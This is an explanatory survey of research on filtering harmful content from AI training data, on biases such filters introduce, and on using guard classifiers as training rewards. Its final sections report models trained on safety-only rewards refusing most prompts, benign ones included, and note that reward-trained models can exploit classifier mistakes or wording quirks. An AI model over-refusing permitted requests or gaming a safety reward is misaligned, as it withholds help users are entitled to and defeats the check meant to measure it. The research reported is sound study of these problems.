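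The larger models fitted this account, since a simple classifier applied to their internal activations recognised toxic text more accurately when they had been trained on more 4chan data. Li and colleagues then used steering, which finds the direction for toxicity and shifts the model's activations away from it as the model writes. The table gives Perspective's average toxicity rating, from 0 to 100, for the models' responses to prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset about demographic groups. Loss measures how badly the model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

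| Steering | Toxicity, clean data | Loss, clean data | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 2.60 | 49.5 | 2.62 |
| Weak | 36.3 | 2.63 | 16.3 | 2.65 |
| Medium | 28.3 | 2.72 | 8.2 | 2.85 |
| Strong | 19.8 | 2.88 | 2.6 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the model trained on 4chan data was more toxic than the clean model. With weak steering, it was less toxic than the clean model was with strong steering, and it lost much less of its ability to predict text. When 4chan made up more than 10% of the training data, toxicity after steering rose again but stayed below that of the clean model.

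The size of the benefit depends on the method of correction. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, reduced toxicity to 38.9 in the clean model and 27.5 in the model whose training data included 10% 4chan. After ordinary fine-tuning on example answers, the scores were much closer, at 39.3 and 37.6. Li and colleagues also attacked the steered models with 200 prompts optimised to produce harmful answers, which succeeded 46% of the time against the clean model and 38.5% against the other, a difference that could be due to chance.

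The models were small, and few developers would add enough 4chan text to make up a tenth of their data. But 5% already helped with preference optimisation, and that is close to the 3.9% of FineWeb pages that Mendu and colleagues estimated to be toxic. The experiment gives developers some reason to leave ordinary levels of toxic text in the corpus if they correct the model afterwards. However, someone who downloads the model can switch steering off, and would then have a more toxic model than one trained on filtered data.

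### Why knowledge and manner behave differently

O'Brien and colleagues tried to reconcile these findings with their own. Scientific facts are precise, and a model learns them from a small number of documents, so deleting those documents can leave a gap in its knowledge. Rudeness, or a willingness to help with a harmful request, takes no precise knowledge. A model can produce an insult from words that are common in a clean corpus. They therefore suggest that the case for keeping bad data applies to manner but not to facts. They call this speculation, and nobody has yet tested it by filtering for both in the same model.

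Experiments with images offer some support. Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, trained the same image generator on sets of about 8 million images with different shares of unsafe images, as judged by the classifier LlavaGuard. They gave each model 9,000 prompts that called for unsafe images and 1,000 harmless ones. With no unsafe training images, 16.6% of the outputs were unsafe. The rate rose to 20.6% when 1.2% of the training images were unsafe and to 26.4% when 9.6% were. Harmless prompts led to unsafe images only about 1% of the time, whatever the training data. Three other classifiers gave different rates but ranked the models with 0%, 1.2% and 5% unsafe data in the same order.

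The effect was strongest for nudity and sexual content, and Friedrich and colleagues found no significant relationship for hate or self-harm. They suggest that a model has to learn what nudity looks like, whereas whether a scene is hateful depends on how its parts fit together. In this respect, nudity is like the biology facts and hate is like manner. Weapons were the largest group of unsafe training images but accounted for only 0.8 points of the 4-point rise at 1.2%. A developer might therefore get more from an image filter by concentrating on sexual content, even where another category is more common in the unsafe data.

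Friedrich and colleagues also investigated why a model trained on no unsafe images still produced so many. When they rebuilt the training set using only images that all four classifiers passed, the rate of unsafe outputs fell only to 13.6%. Images that LlavaGuard had missed can't explain most of the remaining unsafe outputs, so the model was probably combining safe elements into unsafe pictures. Replacing the text encoder, which turns a prompt into numbers, with a safety-trained one lowered the rate more, to 9.6%.

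For a given amount of training, the share of unsafe images mattered more than their number. When Friedrich and colleagues put the same 96,000 unsafe images into a set of 1 million instead of 8 million, unsafe outputs rose from 20.6% to 26.2%. A filter that misses a fixed fraction of unsafe images should lead to a similar rate of unsafe outputs with a corpus of either size. Filtering had no measurable effect on image quality.

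### Tagging, rewriting and annotating instead of deleting

Deleting a document also removes whatever else the model could have learned from it. A developer can instead keep the document and use the classifier's score to decide whether to tag it, rewrite it or add a comment.

Tagging is the simplest of these. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, scored individual sentences or lines and put a "good" marker before those that reached a threshold and a "bad" marker before the rest. The model learns from both kinds of text, and a user who wants good text puts the good marker at the start of the prompt. In models with around 100 million parameters, this method led to less toxic output than fine-tuning after training. It also made the models somewhat less capable, which Korbak and colleagues attributed to ordinary text having no markers. They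 thought leaving some sentences unmarked would help.

Li and colleagues tested a method from Prabhumoye and colleagues that tags each training text with an opening sentence saying whether Perspective rated it toxic. When the model is used, the prompt begins with the sentence for non-toxic text. The method reduced toxicity from 41.4 to 19.0 on ToxiGen prompts, but only from 31.2 to 30.1 on a second set.

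Maini and colleagues combined tagging with rewriting. They inserted a warning marker at random positions in harmful documents, with a 5% chance at each token, so that the model learned to predict the marker wherever text was harmful. Their method, SafeBeam, uses these predictions when the model generates text. It keeps ten possible continuations and discards the half in which the marker is most likely to come next.

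Maini and colleagues gave a language model detailed rules for rewriting pages. When it turns a page into a conversation between a parent and child, they have to discuss every idea in the original, and the parent has to explain straight away why a troubling idea is sensitive. Each sentence also has to be safe if quoted alone. Because this rewriting tries to keep the facts, it suits hate speech better than weapons biology. The researchers turned the most harmful pages into pairs of a harmful request and a refusal.

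Minder and colleagues compared deletion with annotation directly. They trained models with 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens and used the SafeLM classifier to identify harmful documents. One model was trained on all the data unchanged. The filtered model's data still contained the harmful documents, but the model was not trained to predict them, which has much the same effect as deletion. For the annotated models, another language model wrote first-person reflections, averaging 53 tokens, on all the harmful documents and an equal amount of harmless text. The reflections followed a constitution, here a written statement of values. Every model then went through the same post-training on conversations, with answers written in the same reflective voice.

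All the annotated models resisted jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) better than the filtered and unchanged models. Those with annotations from the start of pre-training also followed the constitution more closely and chose the risky option less often in moral dilemmas that the training had not covered. On those dilemmas they beat the unchanged model by 18 percentage points. In smaller models trained on less data, the gap was about 2 points.

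The comparison puts filtering at a disadvantage because most of the documents that the SafeLM classifier flags are false alarms, as the audit found, so the filtered model lost a lot of harmless text. A more precise filter might have done better. But Minder and colleagues also tried combining the two methods on the smaller models, training them on the reflections but not on the harmful documents. These models followed the constitution hardly better than the unchanged one. Reflections on only harmful documents, or only harmless ones, also worked less well than reflections on both. The annotated models therefore seem to have needed the harmful text as well as the reflections on it.

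A model can resist jailbreaks by refusing too much. Minder and colleagues found that Maini and colleagues' SafeLM refused 33.2% of benign prompts, compared with 13.6% to 17.2% for their own small models. When they applied their own post-training to SafeLM's base model, its refusal rate on benign prompts fell to 17.3%, but more jailbreaks succeeded. So part of SafeLM's apparent safety came from its original post-training rather than its pre-training data.

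A developer may be able to add synthetic documents to an existing training mix instead of classifying the whole corpus. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes doing this with only a marginal effect on general ability. Adding documents avoids the classifier's errors, but it leaves any dangerous facts in the corpus.

### When to intervene

A developer who rewrites or tags harmful text can include the results from the start of training or add them later. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens, using Maini and colleagues' data. For some models, the training data included the rewritten and tagged text from the start. Others trained only on safe text for the first 20% or 60% of the tokens, and a final group trained only on safe text throughout.

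With ordinary text generation, the models that trained only on safe text were the least safe before post-training, and those that switched after 20% or 60% of training were the safest. With SafeBeam, starting at the beginning worked best, perhaps because the model had longer to learn which text the warning marker goes with. Sam and colleagues found no clear loss of general ability from starting early. Average scores ranged from 35.6% to 37.2%, and the models that started at the beginning scored highest.

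Starting earlier also means training on more rewritten and tagged text in total, which makes the effect of timing harder to isolate. Sam and colleagues point out that more of this text did not consistently make a model safer. Minder and colleagues controlled for the amount more strictly. They gave one model the reflections throughout pre-training and another the same reflections only in the last phase, with both models training on the same tokens overall. Late reflections were enough to make a model resist jailbreaks, and worked slightly better than early ones. Only early reflections made much difference to how well a model followed the constitution or did on the moral dilemmas.

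So neither team found that a model must see safety data from the start to resist harmful requests, at least with ordinary text generation. But among the models that got safety data later, Sam and colleagues' had first seen only safe text, while Minder and colleagues' had first seen the harmful documents without any comment.

### How later training erodes the benefit

Few people use a model straight after pre-training. Developers fine-tune it, often more than once, and their customers may fine-tune it again for a special purpose. Fine-tuning can undo safety training even when the data is harmless.

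Minder and colleagues fine-tuned their finished models on 60,000 examples of chemistry teaching material. This raised the success rate of direct harmful requests in one benchmark from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, depending on the model, and annotation from the start of pre-training gave no clear protection. The models also followed the constitution less well, but those with early annotations still followed it better than the others. When the team mixed in 3,000 examples from the original safety training, the success rate went back to about 2%.

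After Sam and colleagues fine-tuned their models on school mathematics, the safest with ordinary generation were those that had switched to the rewritten and tagged data after 20% of pre-training. O'Brien and colleagues tested the models released by Maini and colleagues and found that those trained on filtered data did not consistently resist fine-tuning attacks better than those trained on unfiltered data. Prompts containing several examples of harmful answers could still get the filtered models to produce more.

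The same thing happened with images. Friedrich and colleagues fine-tuned their generators on a small set of attractive pictures that all four classifiers had passed as safe. Unsafe outputs rose in every model. Among the models originally trained on about 8 million images, they rose most in the one with the cleanest data, from 16.6% to 25.3%. That model was still safer than the others, but the gap between it and the model with 9.6% unsafe data shrank from 9.8 to 6.9 percentage points. Friedrich and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning made the models more capable and realistic in general, including when they produce unsafe images.

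The effect of filtering out knowledge held up much better under further training. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on Wikipedia articles unrelated to weapons, and the filtered models' scores on WMDP-Bio did not change. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working under the same training. The difference makes sense if filtering keeps the facts out of the model, while circuit breaking only blocks access to them. Training on harmless articles could then weaken the block without teaching the filtered models the missing biology. For toxic language and compliance with harmful requests, the developer has to keep adding safety examples whenever it trains the model further, and it can't make someone who has downloaded the model do the same.

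## Whose text and images does a filter remove by mistake?

The SafeLM audit found that most flagged documents were harmless. But even a filter with high precision can remove a far larger share of one group's harmless text than of another's. Suppose 50,000 of a corpus's 1,000,000 documents are harmful, and 10,000 of the harmless ones are in a minority dialect. The filter catches 45,000 of the harmful documents. It also removes 20% of the harmless documents in the dialect (2,000) and 0.2% of the other 940,000 harmless ones (1,880). The 20% false positive rate for the dialect isn't visible in the filter's precision, which is 45,000 / 48,880, or 92%, or in its overall false positive rate, which is about 0.4%.

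The trained model inherits the change through the group's share of the remaining data. If a group makes up a share s of the corpus, and the filter removes a fraction g of the group's documents and a fraction o of all the others, the group's new share is

s(1 − g) / (s(1 − g) + (1 − s)(1 − o))

When g and o are equal, the group's share of the data stays the same, however much the filter removes. When g is larger, that share falls. A generative model learns to match its training data, so it tends to produce less of whatever the filter has made rare.

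### What the filters did to DALL·E 2

In 2022, OpenAI described how it had filtered the training data for DALL·E 2, an image generator trained on hundreds of millions of captioned images from the internet. The company built classifiers for graphic violence and sexual content and removed the images they flagged. It set the thresholds to favour recall over precision, reasoning that teaching a model something later would be much easier than making it forget something it had learned. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of those images did not violate OpenAI's content policy.

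To test the filters, OpenAI trained another image generator, GLIDE, twice with the same settings, once on filtered data and once on unfiltered data. The filtered version generally produced less explicit and graphic content, as intended, but also fewer images of women. Given the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered version produced more images of men than of women, and the filtered version produced almost only images of men.

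OpenAI suggested two causes. The original dataset may have shown women in sexualised contexts more often than men, in which case even an unbiased filter would remove more pictures of women. The classifiers themselves may also have been biased because of how OpenAI had built them or defined the categories.

The filters used only the images, but every image had a caption, so OpenAI could measure their effect by counting words in the captions. After filtering, "woman" was 14% less frequent and "man" was 6% less frequent, so the ratio of "woman" to "man" fell by about 8.5% (0.86 / 0.94 ≈ 0.915). A shift of that size, spread evenly over all subjects, would hardly turn a mixed group of executives into nearly all men. Either the filters removed some kinds of pictures of women much more often than others, or the model amplified the change, and the word counts aren't enough to tell which.

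### Repairing the balance by reweighting

OpenAI kept the filters and changed how much each remaining image counted in training. It explained the idea with a dataset that is half cats and half dogs. If a filter removes 75% of the dogs and 50% of the cats, the remaining images are one-third dogs and two-thirds cats. Multiplying the training loss for every dog image by 2 restores the balance, because it has the same effect as showing the model each dog twice.

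Real images don't come sorted into two groups, so OpenAI trained a second classifier to work out the weights. It drew equal numbers of images from the unfiltered and filtered datasets and trained the classifier to estimate which dataset each image came from. The weight for an image is

weight = P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image)

If the classifier gives an image a 0.8 probability of coming from the unfiltered set, the image's weight is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, which means that images like it are four times as common in the unfiltered data as in the filtered data. For the cats and dogs, the formula gives each dog a weight of (1/2) / (1/3) = 1.5 and each cat a weight of (1/2) / (2/3) = 0.75, so a dog again counts twice as much as a cat.

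The method works only if the second classifier is fairly crude. Every image still in the dataset has passed the filter, so a classifier that had learned the filter's exact rule would give them all the same weight (0.95 if the filter removed 5% of the images), and the balance of the dataset would not change. OpenAI therefore used a very simple classifier, a single linear layer on top of a small version of CLIP, a model that represents images and text in a common space. It can recognise broad kinds of image that the filter has made rarer, without reliably predicting which individual images the filter would remove.

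OpenAI then fine-tuned the filtered model with these weights, and its behaviour on the biased examples moved much closer to the unfiltered model's. In the weighted captions, the word that filtering had made 14% rarer was only 1% rarer than in the unfiltered data, and the word it had made 6% rarer was 1% more common. The weights also reduced the change in frequency for most of the other words OpenAI checked. They were meant to undo only the bias that filtering had added, and the unfiltered model already favoured male executives.

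Reweighting can't bring back anything that the filter removed completely. If only a few examples of something remain, large weights make the model train repeatedly on the same pictures. The remaining images may also be unusual. Suppose a filter removes most beach photographs of women but keeps their office portraits. Giving the portraits more weight can restore the frequency of "woman" in the captions, but the model will still see few women at the beach.

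Filters are especially likely to remove some subjects by mistake, including artistic nudes. *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (2024) tested three image classifiers on artistic nudes and found that all three wrongly flagged some. The classifiers made significantly more mistakes on contemporary art that had already been censored than on works from WikiArt, an online art collection.

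OpenAI removed less of the training data for its next image generator. According to the *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), the company loosened its broad filters for sexual and violent images and added narrower ones for important subcategories, such as graphic sexualisation and hateful imagery. OpenAI reported that this enlarged the training set and reduced the bias against generating women, but gave no figures for either effect. An early version of DALL·E 3 sometimes produced suggestive images from harmless prompts, most noticeably of women. OpenAI addressed this partly by running a classifier on the model's output, which leaves more of the filtering until after training.

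### Why identity words set off text classifiers

Text classifiers often treat the name of a group as a sign of hate. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) traces this to the labelled data. Many toxic comments target minorities, so words for those minorities appear unusually often in toxic examples. Annotators who don't know African American English also tend to misjudge it as toxic. A classifier trained on these labels can learn to treat the word or the dialect itself as evidence of toxicity.

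Markov and colleagues found this shortcut in OpenAI's own moderation classifier. Earlier versions labelled the phrase "black women." as hateful with high confidence. The classifier could also mistake "all immigrants." for hate, possibly because 17 of the 21 training examples containing that phrase were undesired.

To repair the classifier, the team wrote templates such as "[subject] is selfish" and filled in either a group of people, which made the sentence hateful, or an object such as "black blanket", which made it safe. The pairs show that neither "black" nor "selfish" is enough to make a sentence hateful. But every sentence about a group of people in this template is an insult, so the classifier needs other examples to learn that a neutral sentence about the group is harmless. Adding 69,000 synthetic examples raised the AUPRC for hate on production traffic from 0.417 to 0.551, but that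 figure is an average over all hateful content and doesn't show how far the bias fell. Markov and colleagues acknowledged that some bias remained, and that the word "gay" could still raise the hate score and "her" could raise the sexual score.

An outside audit, *Lost in Moderation* (2025), tested five commercial moderation services in 2024 with more than five million queries. OpenAI's false positive rate was 5.6% on a partly machine-written dataset, 17.1% on long public comments and 41.1% on HateXplain, a collection of short posts. HateXplain's harmless posts often contain slurs or discuss minorities, so the 41.1% rate can't be assumed to hold for ordinary text. In HateXplain, 85% of the sentences containing the audit's neutral words for minority groups were labelled as hate speech, so a classifier trained on such data could easily learn to treat the words themselves as evidence of hate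 speech.

The audit also replaced words for minority groups with words for dominant groups and left the rest of each sentence unchanged. Words for LGBTQ people raised the hate score on every service. OpenAI's service appeared the least biased in this test, although "gay" and "jews" were among the words that contributed most to its false alarms. The tests ended in August 2024, so they don't cover the omni-moderation model that OpenAI released the following month.

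### What the C4 blocklist removed

The best-known audit of a text filter is *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021), which covers C4, the collection of web pages that Longpre and colleagues later used for their toxicity experiments. C4's creators had deleted every page that contained any word on a blocklist originally compiled to keep offensive words out of a search engine's suggestions. Dodge and colleagues recovered the deleted pages and sorted a random sample of 100,000 into 50 clusters by topic. Only 16 clusters, containing 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others dealt with medicine, science, law or politics.

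The filter was more likely to remove pages that mentioned a sexual orientation than pages that mentioned a race or ethnicity. In a small sample that Dodge and colleagues read by hand, 22% of the removed pages mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Several were about same-sex marriage or dating.

To study dialect, the team estimated which variety of English each page was in, using a model trained on 60 million tweets matched by location to US census data. The blocklist had removed 42% of the pages classed as African American English, 32% of those classed as Hispanic-aligned English and 6.2% of those classed as white-aligned English. By the formula for shares, African American English would keep about 62% of its former share of the corpus (0.58 / 0.938). In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) found a similar drop, from 0.11%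 of documents without the blocklist to 0.07% with it.

Both counts depend on the same dialect model, which is unreliable on web pages. Deas and colleagues asked three native speakers of African American English, all with training in linguistics, to check some of its results in C4. Even in the best group, the annotators found features of the dialect in only 44.7% of the texts. Among the texts the model was most confident about, the figure was 23%, and many of the others were lists of search terms or rappers' names. The exact removal rates are therefore doubtful, but a separate tool that detects grammar provides some independent support for the direction. Using it, Deas and colleagues found that every feature of the dialect they looked for, including the missing verb in "he running", was rarer after filtering with the blocklist.

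The blocklist did remove some text that speakers of the dialect would not want a model to copy. The annotators judged texts inappropriate or stereotyped more often in the version without the blocklist. They still found 28.9% of the texts that passed the blocklist inappropriate for a model to generate and 24.5% stereotyped. In some of these, the writer had disguised a blocked word with asterisks or a different spelling.

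### Newer audits of classifiers and quality filters

Replacing a blocklist with a classifier doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Deas and colleagues ran 16 automated filters for language, toxicity or quality on web text, and 13 were more likely to remove African American English than white mainstream English. But the team selected the texts with the same dialect model, keeping those it labeled with at least 80% confidence. If the model mislabeled texts as often here as in C4, many of the supposed dialect texts were lists of names and search terms, which a quality filter should reject.

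Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, counted mentions of named people in samples of Common Crawl. The toxicity classifier from Dolma, an open training corpus, removed 0.9% of mentions of Western women and 0.3% of mentions of Western men. Perspective API showed almost no gap, at 0.13% and 0.11%. Dolma's classifier removed so little text that women's share of all mentions fell only from about 21.5% to 21.4%. The web pages, and the encyclopedia data used to identify people, contributed far more to the imbalance than the filter did. Some of the removals were probably correct, since the occupation that the filters removed most often among Western women was pornographic actor.

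*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) found larger gaps, but in a less representative sample. It compared four filters and three guard models on 72,659 sentences that at least one of the filters had flagged. The table gives the share that each system flagged.

| System | Mentions of cisgender people | Mentions of transgender people |
|---|---|---|
| C4's blocklist | 48.5% | 76.8% |
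| Dolma's toxicity classifier | 23.0% | 20.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 21.5% | 38.1% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% |

Every sentence had already set off a filter, so these rates don't measure false positives on ordinary web text. The sentences about transgender people also contained more blocklisted words, most of them sexual, so the guard models may have flagged them for sexual content rather than identity. Dolma's classifier showed no bias against transgender people here, which suggests developers can avoid some of these errors by choosing a different filter.

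Two linguistics students also read a separate set of 500 sentences, including some that no filter had flagged. They would have kept 88.5% of those that the filters flagged and 91.3% of those that the guard models flagged. Stranisci and colleagues chose many of the sentences because the systems disagreed on them, so these percentages probably overstate how often the systems are wrong.

Filters that aren't designed to detect harm can distort a corpus in similar ways. In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) audited DataComp, a public benchmark for building image datasets. Its standard quality filter uses CLIP to score how well each caption matches its image and keeps the top 30%. The filter was more likely to exclude captions with words such as "lesbian" and "transgender", and it kept English captions at a higher rate than those in any other common language. Among about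 11,000 images in which software detected a single face, there were 42.1% more male faces than female faces before filtering and 63.9% more afterwards. Hong and colleagues call this "exclusion amplification", because the group that started with fewer images also lost a larger share of them. The software guessed each person's gender, but a second method of sorting the faces gave a similar result.

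Filters can also have the opposite bias. When Stranisci and Hardmeier applied a quality filter that keeps text similar to pages popular on Reddit, it removed 44.6% of mentions of Western men and 33.1% of mentions of Western women. A developer who runs a toxicity filter and then a quality filter therefore has to measure their combined effect.

### What the trained model loses

Xu and colleagues measured the effect of biased toxicity labels on a language model. They used four methods to make GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, less toxic. The method closest to filtering was further training on non-toxic comments. The other three used a toxicity classifier or a second language model to steer or select the output.

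They then measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well. With one steering method, perplexity rose by a factor of 2.1 on harmless tweets in white-aligned English and by a factor of 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minorities. To rule out differences in subject matter, the team also compared tweets in African American English with versions of the same tweets in white-aligned English. The original model's perplexity was already about three times as high on the African American English versions. As the team strengthened another steering method, that ratio rose to almost 400.

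That ratio comes from an extreme setting, but human raters also noticed a difference at ordinary settings. They compared continuations from the original and detoxified models for 50 prompts in each dialect. The detoxified models' continuations were less fluent and strayed further from the topic when the prompt was in African American English. Speakers of the dialect might therefore have to switch to another kind of English to get good answers.

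The experiment used a small model and mostly changed it after pre-training, so it can't show how much harm a corpus filter would do. Average test scores may not reveal that harm either. *FineVision* (2025), a paper on an open image-and-text dataset, cites earlier research in which keeping only English captions made a model worse for underrepresented socioeconomic groups but raised its scores on Western-centric benchmarks. A developer who compared the models only on those benchmarks would have chosen the one that served these groups worse.

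## Can a classifier's verdict teach a model what to say?

After pre-training, a developer can use the same kind of classifier that filtered the training data to score the model's own answers, then use the scores to change how it answers. This works well for teaching a model what to avoid. But a moderation classifier only measures whether an answer breaks the policy, and a refusal almost never does. If training rewards only answers that pass the classifier, the model learns to refuse nearly every request, including many harmless ones.

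### Three ways to use a score

Suppose a user writes, "My neighbour keeps blocking my drive. Write a note I can leave on his car." The developer has the model write four answers, and a classifier gives each one a harm score from 0 to 1. The scores in this table are invented.

| Answer | Harm score | Filter (keep below 0.5) | Rank | Reward (1 − score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A refusal | 0.01 | Keep | 1 | 0.99 |
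| A firm, polite note | 0.04 | Keep | 2 | 0.96 |
| A note that calls the neighbour names | 0.45 | Keep | 3 | 0.55 |
| A note that threatens to slash his tyres | 0.92 | Drop | 4 | 0.08 |

To use the scores as a filter, the developer drops the threat and fine-tunes the model on the other three answers. All three then count equally as examples of what to say, so the model learns as much from the insults as from the polite note.

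To use the verdicts as a ranking, the developer pairs better answers with worse ones, such as the refusal over the threat and the polite note over the insults. The developer then trains the model on these pairs with direct preference optimisation or a similar method. If the developer used every possible pair, one would teach the model to refuse instead of writing the polite note.

To use them as a reward, the developer trains the model with reinforcement learning. A common method called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) compares each answer with the others written for the same prompt:

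advantage = (reward − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. The mean reward here is 0.645, so the advantages are about +0.93 for the refusal, +0.85 for the polite note, −0.26 for the insults and −1.53 for the threat. The classifier correctly ranks the threat last by a wide margin, but training on its scores reinforces the refusal slightly more than the polite note the user asked for.

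### Dropping bad answers from fine-tuning data

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *THINKSAFE*, used a guard model as a filter to make reasoning models safer. These models write out intermediate steps before answering, and training them to reason can weaken their earlier safety training. The team had each model answer a public set of harmful and benign prompts, adding an instruction before each harmful one that said it was harmful and that the model should refuse. Llama Guard 3 checked the answers, and the team fine-tuned each model on its own answers that passed.

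Filtering a model's own answers changes the model as little as possible. Let p(y) be the probability that the model gives answer y, and let α be the share of its answers that pass the filter. The filtered data follows the distribution p⁺, which is p(y) / α for answers that pass and 0 for the rest. Lee and colleagues show that for any distribution r over the passing answers,

KL(r ‖ p) = −log α + KL(r ‖ p⁺)

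KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The first term is the same for every r, and the second is 0 only when r equals p⁺, so p⁺ is the distribution of passing answers closest to the original model. Filtering can shift the average of any quality score between 0 and 1 by at most 1 − α, the share of answers dropped. Llama Guard 3 dropped 0.74% of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's answers to benign prompts, so it could shift the average by less than 0.01. This limit applies to the data, which the fine-tuned model may not match exactly.

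Answers from a different model have no such guarantee. When the team trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on answers from a DeepSeek model of similar size, the Qwen3 model's average score on reasoning tests fell by 22.6 percentage points.

A filter leaves the passing answers in their original proportions, so it can't favour the polite note over the refusal. It also can't supply good answers that the model seldom writes. Lee and colleagues tested a version without the refusal instruction. They sampled five answers to each prompt and kept the prompt only if all five passed. If each answer passes with probability α, the prompt survives with probability α⁵, which is 77% for a prompt the model handles safely 95% of the time but only 3% for one it handles safely half the time. Most of the surviving prompts were therefore ones the model already handled well.

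Training on them did not help. The team scored the 8-billion-parameter model by averaging three harmful-answer rates and one refusal rate on harmless prompts, so lower is better. The score rose from 19.6% to 21.3% after training, but with the refusal instruction it fell to 4.5%. The instruction mattered far more than the guard, which had little left to remove. The guard dropped just 0.16% of this model's answers to harmful prompts, a smaller share than it dropped for harmless ones.

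The full method caused little over-refusal. On XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, the model's refusal rate rose from 0.4% to 1.2%. Its rate of harmful answers on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, fell from 35.1% to 9.1%. Llama Guard 3 both filtered the data and judged these answers, but filtering with another guard model, WildGuard, gave a similar rate of 9.6%.

Fine-tuning examples can pass a safety filter and still teach a model to refuse too much. Lee and colleagues also tried an existing method that trains models on refusals that are all preceded by the same thought. These refusals contain nothing that a guard model should reject, but after training on them, the smallest Qwen3 model (0.6 billion parameters) refused 83.6% of XSTest's harmless prompts, up from 5.2%.

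### Turning the score into a reward

The simplest reward is the verdict itself. Alibaba's Qwen team makes Qwen3Guard, a family of guard models that label an answer "safe", "controversial" or "unsafe" and also report whether it is a refusal. In the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), the team tested this reward on a reasoning model:

reward = 1 if the reasoning and the final answer are both "safe", and 0 otherwise

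A "controversial" label gives a reward of 0. This reward is easy to understand, but it doesn't vary with the guard's confidence in its verdict.

Lee and colleagues used the guard's confidence when they compared their filter with reinforcement learning. A guard model gives its verdict as a word, so a developer can read off the probability it assigns to "safe" and to "unsafe":

reward = P(safe) / (P(safe) + P(unsafe))

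If the guard gives "safe" a probability of 0.6, "unsafe" 0.2 and all other words combined 0.2, the reward is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. Dividing by the combined probability of "safe" and "unsafe" leaves the other words out of the calculation.

A finer score also gives the model more to exploit. GRPO subtracts the mean reward for a prompt's answers from each reward and divides by their standard deviation, so it magnifies small differences when all the answers score about the same. Two answers with rewards of 0.98 and 0.99 get advantages of −1 and +1, the same as if their rewards had been 0 and 1. Training can then favour whatever wording makes the guard slightly more confident, even though both answers were fine.

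Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, avoided some of this by ignoring low scores. They took their reward from OpenAI's Moderation API. If m is an answer's highest score in any category, then

safety reward = 1 if m < 0.1, and 1 − m otherwise

In the example, the refusal and the polite note would now both get a reward of 1, the insults 0.55 and the threat 0.08. The team chose the threshold to let the model explore more freely. It then multiplied the safety reward by 1 if the model had laid out its reasoning correctly and by 0 otherwise.

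This experiment, run by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University rather than OpenAI, shows that a classifier offered for live moderation can also supply a reward. The researchers gave the API only the final answer, without the prompt, which removes context the classifier may need. A reply of "Yes, that will work" could be harmless or dangerous, depending on the question.

The team also used the same scores to rank eight answers to each prompt, made four preference pairs from them and trained another copy of the model on the pairs. Reinforcement learning gave a better balance between resisting attacks and answering harmless prompts than this preference training did. Changing the share of harmful prompts hardly affected the results of preference training. Kim and colleagues think reinforcement learning did better because the model could explore new answers as it learned, whereas the pairs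 were fixed in advance. But a model that explores can also find a classifier mistake that earns a high reward and repeat it, while a mistake in a fixed dataset affects only the examples in it.

Filtering can still be the better choice. On the smallest Qwen3 model, filtering lowered Lee and colleagues' overall measure from 48.2% to 29.7%, while GRPO lowered it to 37.0%. Filtering took about 3 hours, including data generation, and GRPO took 21. The GRPO model scored slightly higher on reasoning tests, at 45.7% against 44.0%.

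### What happened when Qwen3Guard supplied the reward

The Qwen team trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model that can either answer directly (non-thinking mode) or reason first (thinking mode). The training prompts were all harmful, some plainly worded and others disguised to get past safeguards. The team had the model write eight answers to each prompt and discarded prompts whose answers were all safe or all unsafe, since equal rewards give the model nothing to learn from. This left about 6,700 samples for non-thinking mode and 13,700 for thinking mode.

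The team trained one version with the binary reward and another with a hybrid reward, which also used WorldPM, a model that scores how helpful an answer is. If h is the WorldPM score, the hybrid reward is:

- min(−10, h) if the reasoning or the answer is unsafe
- min(−5, h) if the answer is a refusal
- h in all other cases

The "min" caps the reward at −10 for an unsafe answer, however helpful it is, and at −5 for a refusal. A refusal therefore usually scores higher than an unsafe answer, but a safe, useful answer scores higher than both. The model can fall back on refusing when it can't produce a better answer.

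The test set had 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 benign ones. A much larger Qwen model and WildGuard judged safety, and WildGuard also counted refusals. Qwen3Guard was not used as a judge because the model had just been trained to score well on it. The last column gives the win rate on Arena-Hard, a test of general helpfulness. All figures are percentages.

| Mode | Reward | Safe (Qwen3-235B) | Safe (WildGuard) | Refusals | Arena-Hard |
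|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-thinking | None (original model) | 47.5 | 64.7 | 12.9 | 9.5 |
| Non-thinking | Safety only | 99.7 | 100.0 | 96.6 | 8.5 |
| Non-thinking | Hybrid | 86.5 | 98.1 | 5.3 | 10.7 |
| Thinking | None (original model) | 43.8 | 59.0 | 6.5 | 13.7 |
| Thinking | Safety only | 99.7 | 100.0 | 95.2 | 11.7 |
| Thinking | Hybrid | 83.4 | 97.4 | 6.2 | 16.6 |

Of the 2,210 test prompts, 2,000 were harmful and 210 benign, so a high refusal rate is not bad in itself. But if the 96.6% rate covers the whole set, the model refused about 2,135 prompts, including at least 135 of the benign ones, or 64%. In thinking mode, the minimum is about 104 benign prompts, or just under half.

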